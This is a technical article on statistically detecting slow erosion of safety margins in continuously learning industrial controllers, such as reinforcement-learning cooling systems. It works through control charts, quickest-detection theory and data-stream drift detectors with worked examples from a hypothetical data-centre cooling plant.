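# Detecting gradual erosion of safety margins in continuously learning control systems

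## Safety margins, learning controllers and how a margin shrinks

A control system keeps a physical process close to a chosen state. A thermostat does this for a room, an autopilot for an aircraft, and a building management system for the chillers, pumps and fans that cool an office block. Most control systems use feedback control. A sensor measures some quantity, and the controller compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve, motor or heater according to the difference. Controllers are often arranged in layers, with an upper one choosing the setpoints that the lower ones hold.

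Every process also has operating limits, which are values of a variable, or edges of a region of states, that the system must not cross because it would fail or become unsafe. The pressure at which a vessel bursts is one example. The safety margin is the distance between where the system operates and such a limit. Designers leave a margin because loads vary, sensors err and equipment ages. But margins cost money. Keeping a server room further below its temperature limit, for example, takes more electricity. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a common compromise, in which the company keeps the temperature and humidity boundaries of its data centres fixed and uses a learned controller to find the cheapest airflow within them.

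Margin erosion is a lasting decrease in the safety margin. An ordinary alarm will usually catch a single large decrease. Erosion in steps too small to trigger any alarm is harder to detect, and a controller whose rules change a little every day can produce such steps for months.

### Learning controllers in service

A continuously learning controller uses operating data to adjust its parameters while in service, either at every step or in frequent batches. Parameters are the internal numbers that determine how the controller responds to a given reading. Many such controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts toward the actions that receive higher rewards.

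*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) gives the fullest public description of a continuously learning controller. In 2021, DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane let the controller run the chiller plants of a university and of a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, it chose new setpoints and on/off commands. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use, so using less energy scored higher. Every day, it retrained the neural networks that predicted the effects of each possible action, using all the data collected so far. In three-month trials, it used about 9% less energy than Trane's conventional rules at one site and 13% less at the other.

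Among systems running in 2025 and 2026, the closest to that pattern is a controller for the liquid cooling of AI servers. Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX blueprint* (2025), a vendor's own account, reports that the company trained the starting version in simulation (the batch part) and then let it learn for several hours on production NVIDIA machines with live workloads (the online part), which further improved its temperature control. Phaidra gives no schedule for updates after those first hours. In March 2026, it announced cooling control on production NVIDIA platforms, together with CoreWeave and Applied Digital (Phaidra, 2026).

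Some process plants use learning controllers more cautiously. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) put several reinforcement-learning agents in direct control of acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and then connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions. First results showed 10% to 15% lower use of steam and of amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gas. In Yokogawa's account, all the learning happened before commissioning. The same algorithm runs a distillation column for the chemical company ENEOS Materials, where a new version of the model took over in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) notes that the model resumed operation after a routine shutdown without retraining.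 An ENEOS manager quoted in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* said the company left conventional controllers alone where they worked well and looked for a process that still needed frequent operator actions.

On power networks, the learned component tends to sit one level higher. Grid operators pay for reserve, which is standby capacity that covers the gap between expected and actual demand. NESO's *ESO Reserve Reform* (2024) describes how Britain's operator moved from lookup tables, prepared before each season from three years of data, toward machine-learning models that recommend between 400 and 4,000 MW depending on wind, temperature and time of day. The recommendation for each half-hour changes with conditions, which can happen even if the model's parameters are frozen. NESO says the models continue to take in new data but gives no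 timetable for refitting them. *Dynamic reserve data driven and market based uncertainty management for grid operations* (2026) describes how MISO, an operator in the United States, also uses machine-learning forecasts to set its reserve requirements.

Controllers that demonstrably learn online are therefore a minority. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports growing use of AI in data-centre cooling, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms. Some of the best field results come from controllers trained only on old logs. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan et al. (2025) ran one for 2,000 hours in a production data centre and saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy without violating a constraint. In practice, operators therefore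 have to look for erosion both between successive versions of a controller and in the plant while the version stays the same.

### Rasmussen's model of migration

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the standard explanation of why a system moves toward its limit when nobody wants it to. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation's possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the edge of safe performance. Management pushes work away from economic failure, and staff push it away from overload by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move work toward the safety boundary, where no steady force pushes back. People also keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian movement of gas molecules. These variations alone would have no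 consistent direction, but the two constant pressures turn them into a systematic migration.

A safety margin can erode through steps that each seem reasonable. Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where people responsible for cargo, passengers, scheduling and docking had each economised within their own department and no one could see the combined effect. Layered protection makes this worse. When a plant has several independent defences, a breach of one has no immediate visible effect, so the defences can decay while results stay good. People then treat the good results as a reason to go further. In *The Operations Gradient*, Brooker reports safety researcher Richard Cook's remark that repeated success leads people to believe the margin is too conservative and that they could use some of it.

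Rasmussen argued largely from investigations of accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which is a weakness because an investigator who knows the outcome will find a path that leads to it. *Rasmussen and practical drift* records two related objections from the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel. Dekker points out that departures from procedure precede safe outcomes as well as accidents, so a departure does not prove that margin has been lost. Hollnagel holds that such adaptation is normally a "drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. A simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the migration, but it starts from the forces Rasmussen proposed, so it can show only that those forces would be enough to cause it. Rasmussen's model is a good reason to look for movement, but it cannot be used to determine whether a particular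 movement is harmful.

Much of it carries over to a learning controller, in places almost literally. The cost pressure becomes the reward. If warmer operation is cheaper, the best-scoring permitted action will often lie right at a constraint. The small variations become exploration, the practice of sometimes choosing an action with uncertain effects in order to gather data. Even the margin that looks too conservative has a counterpart. The controller of Luo and colleagues keeps an action only if, for every reading with an upper limit,

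μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average forecast of that reading's peak by a group of separately trained networks, σ is the spread among their forecasts, α is a caution factor and u is the limit. The term ασ acts as a buffer. Networks tend to agree more about conditions they have seen often, so σ will usually fall as the plant spends time near the limit, and the buffer then narrows without anyone having decided to narrow it. With α = 2, a fall in σ from 0.5 to 0.2 °C cuts the buffer from 1.0 to 0.4 °C. If the forecasts are right, the controller has merely shed needless caution. If a sensor has slipped out of calibration, the networks may all agree on a wrong number. Rasmussen's warning fits this case exactly: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

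The rest of the model concerns organisations. A controller does not tire, so it has no equivalent of the pull toward less work. Safety campaigns, management priorities and legislation affect only the people around it, but those people set its constraints. During the chiller trials, the engineers found that the filters sometimes left no permitted action, and that the old rules allowed actions that the new controller could not take. Together with Trane, they relaxed some constraints, which is the kind of locally sensible adjustment that Rasmussen had in mind. The change was probably sensible, since the old rules had also been violating limits that the engineers had set too tight.

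### Three routes to a smaller margin

A margin shrinks most obviously when the operating point moves toward the limit. Phaidra claims that its controller removes temperature spikes, which lets a site save power by running warmer coolant. The average temperature moves closer to the limit, but the peaks shrink, so the site may be no worse off from day to day. It depends more on the controller, however, because any spikes that came back would start from a higher temperature. Rasmussen expected this sort of exchange. When designers widen a margin, adaptation tends to use up the gain, and safety then depends on how much room remains for recovery.

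A margin can also shrink while operation stays the same, because the limit moves. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose capacity over months to years as mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion foul their heat exchangers, and that cleaning restores it immediately. If a plant removes 800 kW of heat and fouling cuts its capacity from 1,000 kW to 900 kW, its margin halves from 200 kW to 100 kW, although the servers still receive the same cooling. Temperature sensors drift over similar periods, so the margin the operator sees may be larger or smaller than the real one.

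The last way a margin can shrink is through loss of the reserve for correcting upsets. The margin then depends on how the available reserve compares with the largest upset the system has to absorb, and ordinary readings may show nothing unusual. In the British reserve project, NESO wanted to always hold enough reserve for the level of risk it had chosen to accept, while paying for as little excess as possible. A model that slightly underestimated rare forecasting errors would look successful on nearly every day of the year. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, Cook calls the sudden disappearance of such slack "going solid". Feedback can also use up reserve unnoticed, for example by opening a valve a little further each week to hold the same temperature, an effect known as masking.

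### Slow change in numbers

Statisticians distinguish sudden changes from gradual drift. The simplest gradual drift to calculate with is a ramp, which has a constant rate. Any detection method can give a false alarm when nothing has changed, or respond late to a real change. Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. Making the alarm more sensitive shortens the delay but raises more false alarms. For a slow ramp, even a small reduction in delay brings many more false alarms, because the change stays smaller than the ordinary scatter of the data for a long time.

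In a hypothetical data-centre cooling plant, operators record the air temperature at the hottest server inlet each day. The readings average 24.0 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The limit is 27 °C, so the margin is 3.0 °C, or six standard deviations. Because warmer air is cheaper to supply, the learning controller's daily updates raise the average by 0.005 °C a day, a hundredth of a standard deviation.

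| Days since the ramp began | Average inlet temperature | Margin left | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 °C | 3.00 °C | 0 |
| 30 | 24.15 °C | 2.85 °C | 0.3 |
| 100 | 24.50 °C | 2.50 °C | 1 |
| 300 | 25.50 °C | 1.50 °C | 3 |
| 600 | 27.00 °C | 0 | 6 |

Comparing one day with the next would not reveal this rise, because two readings a day apart differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C, some 140 times the daily rise. Waiting for a reading above the limit would probably catch it late. If the scatter is normally distributed and each day is independent of the others, the chance that at least one reading has passed 27 °C reaches one half only around day 390, when the average is nearly 26 °C and about two-thirds of the margin has gone. An alarm on day 200 would have left 2.0 °C of margin and 400 days in which to act.

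Engineers and safety researchers have proposed five ways to get that earlier alarm. Operators can test the data statistically for change, watch how hard the controller must work to hold its setpoint, measure the distance to the limit directly, or compare each new version of the controller with its predecessors. They can also follow the trend in minor exceedances, which are recorded crossings of a preset value stricter than the operating limit.

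The five disagree on four questions. The first is whether an alarm should compare the present with a fixed past or a recent one. The second is whether anyone can recognise a harmful drift before outcomes have shown the harm. The third is whether a method can separate erosion from the harmless effects of season, load and operating regime. The fourth is whether the people in charge will act on a trend that is visible on the chart, or whether drift is invisible from the inside, as Dekker maintains.

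## Control charts and the theory of fastest detection

In the hypothetical cooling plant, one reading 0.1 °C above normal means nothing, because daily readings scatter by 0.5 °C. But the average of 100 independent readings scatters by only 0.05 °C, so an average 0.1 °C above normal is two standard deviations high and harder to dismiss. Statistical change detection relies on this arithmetic. Engineers record how the plant behaves in a known normal state, then add up small departures from that record until the total is too large to put down to chance. They do not need to know how the controller works or why the temperature is rising, and they can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. For the simplest kind of change, this procedure has been proved to react at least as fast as any other with the same false-alarm rate.

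### Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts

A control chart plots successive measurements against limits, and a value outside the limits raises an alarm. It is convenient to convert each reading x into a standard score first:

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation in the normal state. In the cooling plant, a reading of 24.5 °C has z = 1.

The Shewhart chart raises an alarm when z goes above 3 or below −3. In the cooling plant, the upper limit is 25.5 °C. If the readings are normally distributed and nothing has changed, a reading falls outside these limits with probability 0.0027, so the average run length, the mean number of samples before an alarm, is 1/0.0027, or about 370. The chart tests each reading separately, so it can miss a small shift even when a hundred days in a row are slightly warm.

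The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and updates it with every reading:

S = max(0, S + z − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

The reference value k is subtracted from every reading, so S tends to fall when the process is normal and to climb when the mean has risen by more than k. Keeping S from falling below zero prevents a long healthy period from building up a negative total that a later rise would first have to cancel. The threshold h sets how much evidence is required for an alarm. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the usual rule, which sets k to half the shift that the engineer most wants to catch. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, is used to detect a fall in the mean.

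An exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, smooths the readings instead of adding them:

w = λz + (1 − λ) × (previous w), with an alarm when w is further from zero than L√(λ/(2 − λ))

This limit applies once the chart has been running for a while; it is narrower for the first readings. The constant λ is the weight of the newest reading. With λ = 1, the chart is a Shewhart chart, and with a small λ it averages over a long period. The constant L sets the width of the limits.

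The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with 15 simulated readings whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No reading leaves the three-sigma limits. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 stands at 0.14 before the rise and then goes through 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, which raises an alarm at the fifth reading after the change. The same chapter compares average run lengths over a range of sudden shifts:

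| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart, three-sigma limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 samples, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart, and gives slightly fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for large shifts, so many engineers run both together.

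The advantage of the CUSUM comes entirely from what S has accumulated. If an operator treats each daily controller update as a new system and resets S to zero, and there is only one reading a day, an alarm needs a single reading 5.5 standard deviations above normal, which is worse than a Shewhart chart. A better option after a major change is the "headstart" described in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, which restarts S at h/2 instead of zero. This shortens the average time to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 samples to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 samples to 430.

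### The fastest possible alarm

To work out how much faster than CUSUM a procedure could be, statisticians need a single measure of delay. In 1971, the American statistician Gary Lorden proposed judging a procedure by its worst average delay across every possible starting time of the change and every possible run of data before it. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) recount the two main results in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*. Lorden proved that CUSUM minimizes this worst-case delay in the limit where false alarms become very rare. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at a given false-alarm rate. Both proofs assume independent readings and a sudden change from one known distribution to another.

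The optimal rule adds up log-likelihood ratios. Each one is the logarithm of the ratio of a reading's probability after the change to its probability before. For normally distributed readings whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, that logarithm is δ(z − δ/2). Apart from the constant factor δ, this is the term z − k in the CUSUM formula, with k = δ/2.

The average value of the logarithm after the change is the information per sample, I, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, give the resulting delay to first order, meaning that they keep only the largest term:

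delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

where γ is the mean number of samples between false alarms. For a shift of δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2, so halving the shift makes the delay four times as long. False alarms behave much more kindly, since making them ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the numerator. As a check, γ = 465 and δ = 1 give 6.14/0.5, or about 12.3 samples, while the tabulated run length is 10.4. The formula is somewhat too pessimistic at this false-alarm rate because it leaves out a constant that shrinks in importance only as γ grows.

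### The delay for a ramp

Safety margins seldom erode in a single jump, and the classical proofs do not cover a mean that keeps changing. Liang and colleagues extended the theory to this case. They replace the fixed amount of information per sample with a growth function g(n), the total information expected in the first n readings after the change. To first order, the shortest possible worst-case delay is the number of readings n at which g(n) reaches ln(1/α), where α = 1/γ is the false-alarm rate.

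Their own worked cases are an exponential rise and a change that fades, but a ramp follows directly. Let the mean rise by s standard deviations per sample from a known normal state. After i samples it has moved by si, so that reading carries information (si)²/2. Adding these up gives

g(n) = (s²/2)(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ s²n³/6

Information grows as the cube of time. Setting g(n) equal to ln(1/α) and solving for n gives

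delay ≈ (6 ln(1/α) / s²)^(1/3)

and multiplying by s gives the distance moved by then:

displacement ≈ (6s ln(1/α))^(1/3)

The cooling plant warms by 0.005 °C a day, so s = 0.01. The table uses α = 1/370, the false-alarm rate of a three-sigma Shewhart chart, and also includes a ramp ten times slower than the plant's.

| Slope per day | Delay | Displacement | Rise in inlet temperature | Margin left |
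|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.01 (0.005 °C) | 71 days | 0.71 standard deviations | 0.35 °C | 2.65 °C |
| s = 0.001 (0.0005 °C) | 329 days | 0.33 standard deviations | 0.16 °C | 2.84 °C |

With a fixed reference, a slower ramp is detected later but after less movement. When the slope falls by a factor of ten, the delay grows by a factor of 4.6 and the displacement shrinks by a factor of 2.2. A slow ramp therefore uses up less of the safety margin before it is detected, even if its individual steps are too small to notice. This result depends on the reference staying fixed, because a moving reference, such as the last 30 days, absorbs part of the ramp into what counts as normal.

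Because evidence grows with the cube of time, shortening the delay on a slow ramp greatly increases the number of false alarms. Halfway to the alarm on the faster ramp, at about day 35, the data contain only one-eighth of the evidence required. For the same reason, reducing false alarms adds little delay. Cutting them from one in 370 days to one in 3,700 lengthens the delay on the faster ramp from 71 days to 79. On the slower ramp the cut is close to essential, because at the original rate a false alarm comes about once a year and the true one takes almost as long to arrive, so an engineer who got an alarm could not tell which it was. With one false alarm in ten years, the delay on the slower ramp is still only 367 days.

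Liang and colleagues require information to keep accumulating faster than the logarithm of time. A ramp easily satisfies this condition, but a disturbance that fades quickly enough may not. This matters for control systems because masking can make a fault's effect on the measured temperature fade in this way.

### Published run lengths under drift

These delays are all asymptotic benchmarks, which become accurate as false alarms become very rare. One false alarm every 370 days is too frequent to meet that condition. Engineers can check real charts against the benchmarks because statisticians have published average run lengths under linear drift for decades. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991), by Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, covered Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts. F. F. Gan published separate tables for EWMA and CUSUM charts in 1991 and 1992, and Zou, Liu and Wang compared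 the two types again in 2009.

The statistician Sven Knoth reprints many of these numbers in the documentation of his software package, spc. The EWMA figures below come from his *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, the CUSUM figures from *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, and the Shewhart figures from *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*. Slopes are in standard deviations per sample. A one-sided chart tests only for a rise.

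| Chart | Calculated by | Samples between false alarms | Slope 0.001 | Slope 0.01 | Slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limits at 3.07 | Aerne and others | 465 | – | 96 | 19.1 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.133 | Aerne and others | 465 | – | 54 | 13.1 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.676 | Gan | 500 | 289 | 82 | 17.0 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.047 | Gan | 500 | 185 | 53 | 15.3 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.035, one-sided | Zou and others | about 1,730 | 215 | 56 | 15.5 |
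| CUSUM, k = 0.25, one-sided | Zou and others | about 1,730 | 231 | 57 | 15.4 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.75, one-sided | Zou and others | about 1,730 | 317 | 69 | 14.2 |

The choice between CUSUM and EWMA hardly matters. At the same false-alarm rate and a slope of 0.01, the detection delays of the best of each differ by about one sample. Tuning matters more, and a long memory (a small k or λ) works better for slow drift. In the cooling plant, Gan's chart with λ = 0.047 would raise an alarm when the weighted average passed 24.20 °C. This would take about 53 days on average, by which time the true mean would have risen by 0.26 °C. A Shewhart chart would take 96 days, and the mean would have risen by 0.48 °C. Supplementary runs rules, which also raise an alarm for patterns such as ten readings in a row on the same side of the mean, cut the Shewhart chart's delay to between 73 and 84 days. The Shewhart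 chart is faster for very fast drift. At a slope of one standard deviation per sample, it needs 3.35 samples, while the EWMA with λ = 0.133 needs 3.58.

At a slope of 0.01, the benchmark is about 72 samples for charts with 465 or 500 samples between false alarms, and 76 for those with 1,730. The Shewhart chart and the EWMA with λ = 0.676 are slower than the benchmark, but all the other charts in the table are faster. The 71 days worked out above are therefore not a lower limit on detection delay. The benchmark's scaling with slope is more reliable than its absolute value. As the slope falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the delay of the one-sided EWMA still grows and the displacement still shrinks, from 0.56 to 0.22 standard deviations.

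On the slowest ramps, though, the charts detect drift less quickly than their run lengths suggest. At a slope of 0.0001, Gan's chart with λ = 0.047 has an average run length of 424 samples, against 500 with no drift. After 424 samples the mean has moved by only 0.04 standard deviations, so most of those alarms are false alarms that happened to come after the drift had started.

The calculations also assume that the drift begins when the chart starts, which Knoth, in *Steady-state average run length(s)*, calls the older, zero-state convention. In practice a chart will usually have been running for some time, but this changes the delay only slightly. In a simulation that Knoth reports for an EWMA with λ = 0.1 and a slope of 0.1, the average delay was 12.99 samples when the drift began with the chart and 12.78 when it began at sample 51.

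### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM is optimal only for the shift size chosen in advance, but a ramp passes through every size. Abeygunawardana (2007), in *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes*, simulated running several charts at once to address this. Combining charts increases false alarms. A CUSUM with k = 0.2 and a Shewhart chart, each with 1,000 samples between false alarms, had 510 when run together, and adding a second CUSUM with k = 0.8 reduced this to about 384. Each chart's threshold must therefore be raised to keep the overall false-alarm rate acceptable. With that correction, two to four CUSUMs and a Shewhart chart gave good protection over a wide range of shifts, and further charts added little.

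A likelihood-ratio chart deals with the problem more directly. It considers every possible starting time for the change and every possible size, and uses whichever combination explains the data best. For a ramp in normally distributed readings, the quantity to watch is

G = the largest value, over all possible starting days, of (Σ j·z)² / (2 Σ j²)

where j counts the days since the supposed start. The formula gives late readings more weight than early ones, because a ramp shows most clearly at its end. If only warming matters, starting days for which Σ j·z is negative do not count. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation from Virginia Tech, develops a chart of this type that leaves the engineer no tuning parameters to choose. At the alarm it also supplies estimates of when the drift began and how fast it is. For a learning controller the starting date could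 be worth as much as the alarm, since the engineers can look up what the controller was learning at the time.

Not knowing the slope adds little to the detection delay. Liang and colleagues proved that a likelihood-ratio chart reaches the same first-order delay as a chart given the true parameters, and in their simulations the two performed almost alike when the window of past data was long enough. Han and Tsung (2004), in *A generalized EWMA control chart and its comparison with the optimal EWMA*, found that for sudden shifts and very rare false alarms, a likelihood-ratio chart did better than CUSUM and EWMA charts except at the shift those charts were tuned for. For linear drift, Zou, Liu and Wang found that a likelihood-ratio chart built for a trend performed best overall when false alarms were very rare.

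A likelihood-ratio chart takes more computation than CUSUM, which needs only the latest reading and the previous total. The likelihood-ratio chart has to reconsider every possible starting time, and Liang and colleagues show by example that a new reading can move the most likely starting time backwards, so old data can't be safely discarded. Engineers limit the work by searching only a recent window. In theory, the window must be at least as long as the expected delay, which for the cooling plant means more than 71 days; a conventional 30-day window would discard early evidence that the chart needs. Xie and colleagues reduce the computation by estimating the shift from a short window and then applying the ordinary CUSUM update, but their proof is for a sudden change. With one reading a day, any modern computer can run the full search.

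Liang and colleagues also tried their chart on a real gradual change, the rise in COVID-19 cases in three American counties in the summer of 2021. They used 20 days of flat case numbers as the baseline and set the false-alarm rate at one in 1,000. The raw numbers varied widely, but the chart's statistic stayed near zero until about late July, then rose steeply past the threshold in all three counties. The result is encouraging, but an epidemic grows exponentially and soon becomes obvious, unlike a temperature that rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation a day.

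### Correlated readings and an estimated normal state

Practitioners object that the theory so far hardly describes a control system, because it assumes independent readings and a perfectly known normal state. In a real plant, successive readings are often correlated, since a warm day tends to follow a warm day, and engineers have to estimate μ₀ and σ₀ from past data.

If an engineer ignores correlation between readings, a run of warm days pushes S upward although nothing has changed, and false alarms become more frequent. Suppose that each day's departure from normal is φ times the previous day's plus fresh random noise. The variance of a long sum of readings is then (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be for independent readings, which is three times as large for φ = 0.5. The standard fix is to chart the errors of a forecast instead of the readings. Here the forecast for today is the normal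 temperature plus φ times yesterday's departure from it, and the errors are independent.

The correction does not fix the second problem, because much of a slow rise is already in yesterday's reading, so it enters the forecast and drops out of the error. For a ramp, the information per reading is multiplied by (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), and the delay by the cube root of the inverse. In the cooling plant, φ = 0.5 lengthens the benchmark delay from 71 days to 102, by which time the rise is 0.51 °C. With φ = 0.8, the delay is 147 days and the rise is 0.74 °C, a quarter of the margin. Taking readings more often does not avoid this, because temperatures five minutes apart are so strongly correlated that 288 readings a day carry far less than 288 times the information of one.

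Liang and colleagues add that the average time between false alarms can be misleading for correlated data, because a few extremely long runs can raise the average even when many others end early. They recommend capping the probability of a false alarm in every period of a given length, for example at 5% in any 30 days. Their main results still hold under that criterion, provided that each likelihood is conditional on the earlier readings. The objection is therefore right that the delays in the published tables are too short for most control data, but it does not invalidate the method.

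Estimating the normal state is the harder problem. Xie and colleagues note that the estimation error becomes negligible with enough historical data, but a slow ramp requires a lot of it. The mean of 16 independent daily readings has a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations, so the estimate will be off by more than that about one time in three. JMP, a maker of statistical software, lists an average run length of 465 samples for a standard CUSUM when the mean equals its assumed value, and 139 when the two differ by 0.25 standard deviations. A baseline error of that size therefore more than triples the false alarms. If the baseline is too warm by that much, the warming ramp has to climb for an extra 25 days before it reaches the estimated normal value. A baseline of 100 days reduces the standard error to 0.1 standard deviations, but if the readings are correlated with φ = 0.5, the same precision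 takes about 300 days.

A continuously learning controller may not run for 300 days without drifting. If the engineers collect a 100-day baseline after the ramp has begun, its mean will be 24.25 °C, and the chart will treat 0.25 °C of lost margin as normal from then on. Abeygunawardana cites a related warning from the statisticians Hawkins and Olwell that aiming a chart at very small shifts can do harm, because every process has some natural variation of that size. Gan's chart for slow drift is vulnerable to both problems. Its limit is 0.20 °C above the baseline, which lets it detect drift quickly, but a slightly wrong baseline or a mild change in the weather could also trigger it.

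## Drift detectors for data streams

Machine-learning researchers faced the same baseline problem in data streams, which are sequences of readings, such as electricity prices or network traffic, that keep arriving and may never settle. They developed drift detectors, which estimate what is normal from the stream itself and can trigger relearning when that estimate no longer holds. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the usual cycle. A model predicts the next outcome, the true outcome arrives, and a statistical test checks whether the model's error rate has risen significantly. If it has, the program discards old data and retrains the model on newer data.

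### Changed inputs and changed relations

Concept drift is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard division into virtual drift, a change in the inputs, and real drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the cooling plant, a heatwave is a virtual drift, because there are more hot afternoons but the plant responds to each as before. Mineral scale in a heat exchanger causes real drift, because the same settings now produce warmer air.

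A change in the inputs alone calls for a different response from real drift, which is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Oda (2026) points out in *What Changed?* that a detector that monitors prediction errors treats every alarm as real drift, although errors also rise when a model receives unfamiliar inputs. When only the inputs had changed, retraining in Oda's experiment used 2,000 examples with known outcomes and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Detectors that monitor only the inputs don't need known outcomes, but they missed every case of real drift.

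The ramp in the cooling plant is a virtual drift in this sense. The controller chooses slightly warmer settings each day, but the plant's response to a given setting does not change. A model that forecasts temperature from those settings can therefore stay accurate as the temperature rises to the limit.

### DDM and EDDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. It marks each prediction as right or wrong. After i predictions it has an error rate p and a standard deviation

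s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM records p and s when p + s is lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. It then trains a new model on the examples received since the warning. If the error falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

The recorded minimum works as a fixed reference that nobody has to set in advance. The weakness is in p, which averages over the whole history since the last reset. Suppose that the error rate has been steady for N predictions and then rises by b with each new one. After t more predictions the true rate has risen by bt, but p has risen by only

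bt² / (2(N + t))

If the cooling plant's controller makes a forecast every five minutes, it makes about 100,000 in a year. In this example, 10% of them miss by more than some tolerance during the first year, and that share then climbs steadily towards 20% over the second. After 35 days of drift, the true error rate is 11%, while p is 10.05%. If the errors are independent, DDM declares drift after about 76 days, when the true rate is 12.2% and p is 10.2%. By then, an average over the latest 10,000 forecasts would be more than five standard deviations above normal. With five years of steady history instead of one, the delay is about 105 days. The delay doesn't grow more than this because a longer history also lowers s_min, which tightens the threshold.

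In Gama and colleagues' first tests, DDM showed signs of trouble with gradual change. On an artificial dataset with a sudden reversal, it cut a neural network's final error from 48.9% to 1.9%. On the one dataset they labelled gradual, it cut the network's error only from 23.3% to 22.5%, though it cut a decision tree's from 20.5% to 10.9%.

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) tracks the number of predictions between consecutive errors instead of the error rate. It records the highest value reached by the average distance between errors plus two standard deviations, and declares drift when the current value falls below 90% of it. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes EDDM as much more sensitive to gradual change than DDM, which can struggle when drift is very slow. But EDDM is also prone to false alarms. It starts testing after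 30 errors, when chance alone moves the average distance by about 18%, so a 10% fall is weak evidence of drift. In Oda's tests, EDDM raised a false alarm in every run, and none of the settings Oda tried for EDDM or DDM avoided false alarms on unchanging data.

### Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page-Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM. It takes the difference between each reading and the average of all readings so far, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total rises far enough above its lowest point. *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025) describes it as a test for sustained, gradual deviations.

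The Page-Hinkley test's performance depends on when the drift starts. If the cooling plant begins to warm on the day the test begins, the running average rises half as fast as the temperature, so subtracting it removes half of the warming. If 1,000 normal days come first, then after 60 days of warming the temperature has risen by 0.30 °C and the running average by less than 0.01 °C. The test then performs almost like a CUSUM with a known baseline. A long history therefore helps Page-Hinkley, which uses it only as a reference, but in DDM it dilutes the evidence of drift.

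ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own length of history. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007). It keeps a window of recent values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and considers every way of splitting the window into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

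ε = √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) / 2 )

where n is the length of the window and δ caps the chance of a false cut at each step, ADWIN drops the oldest values and tests again. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change.

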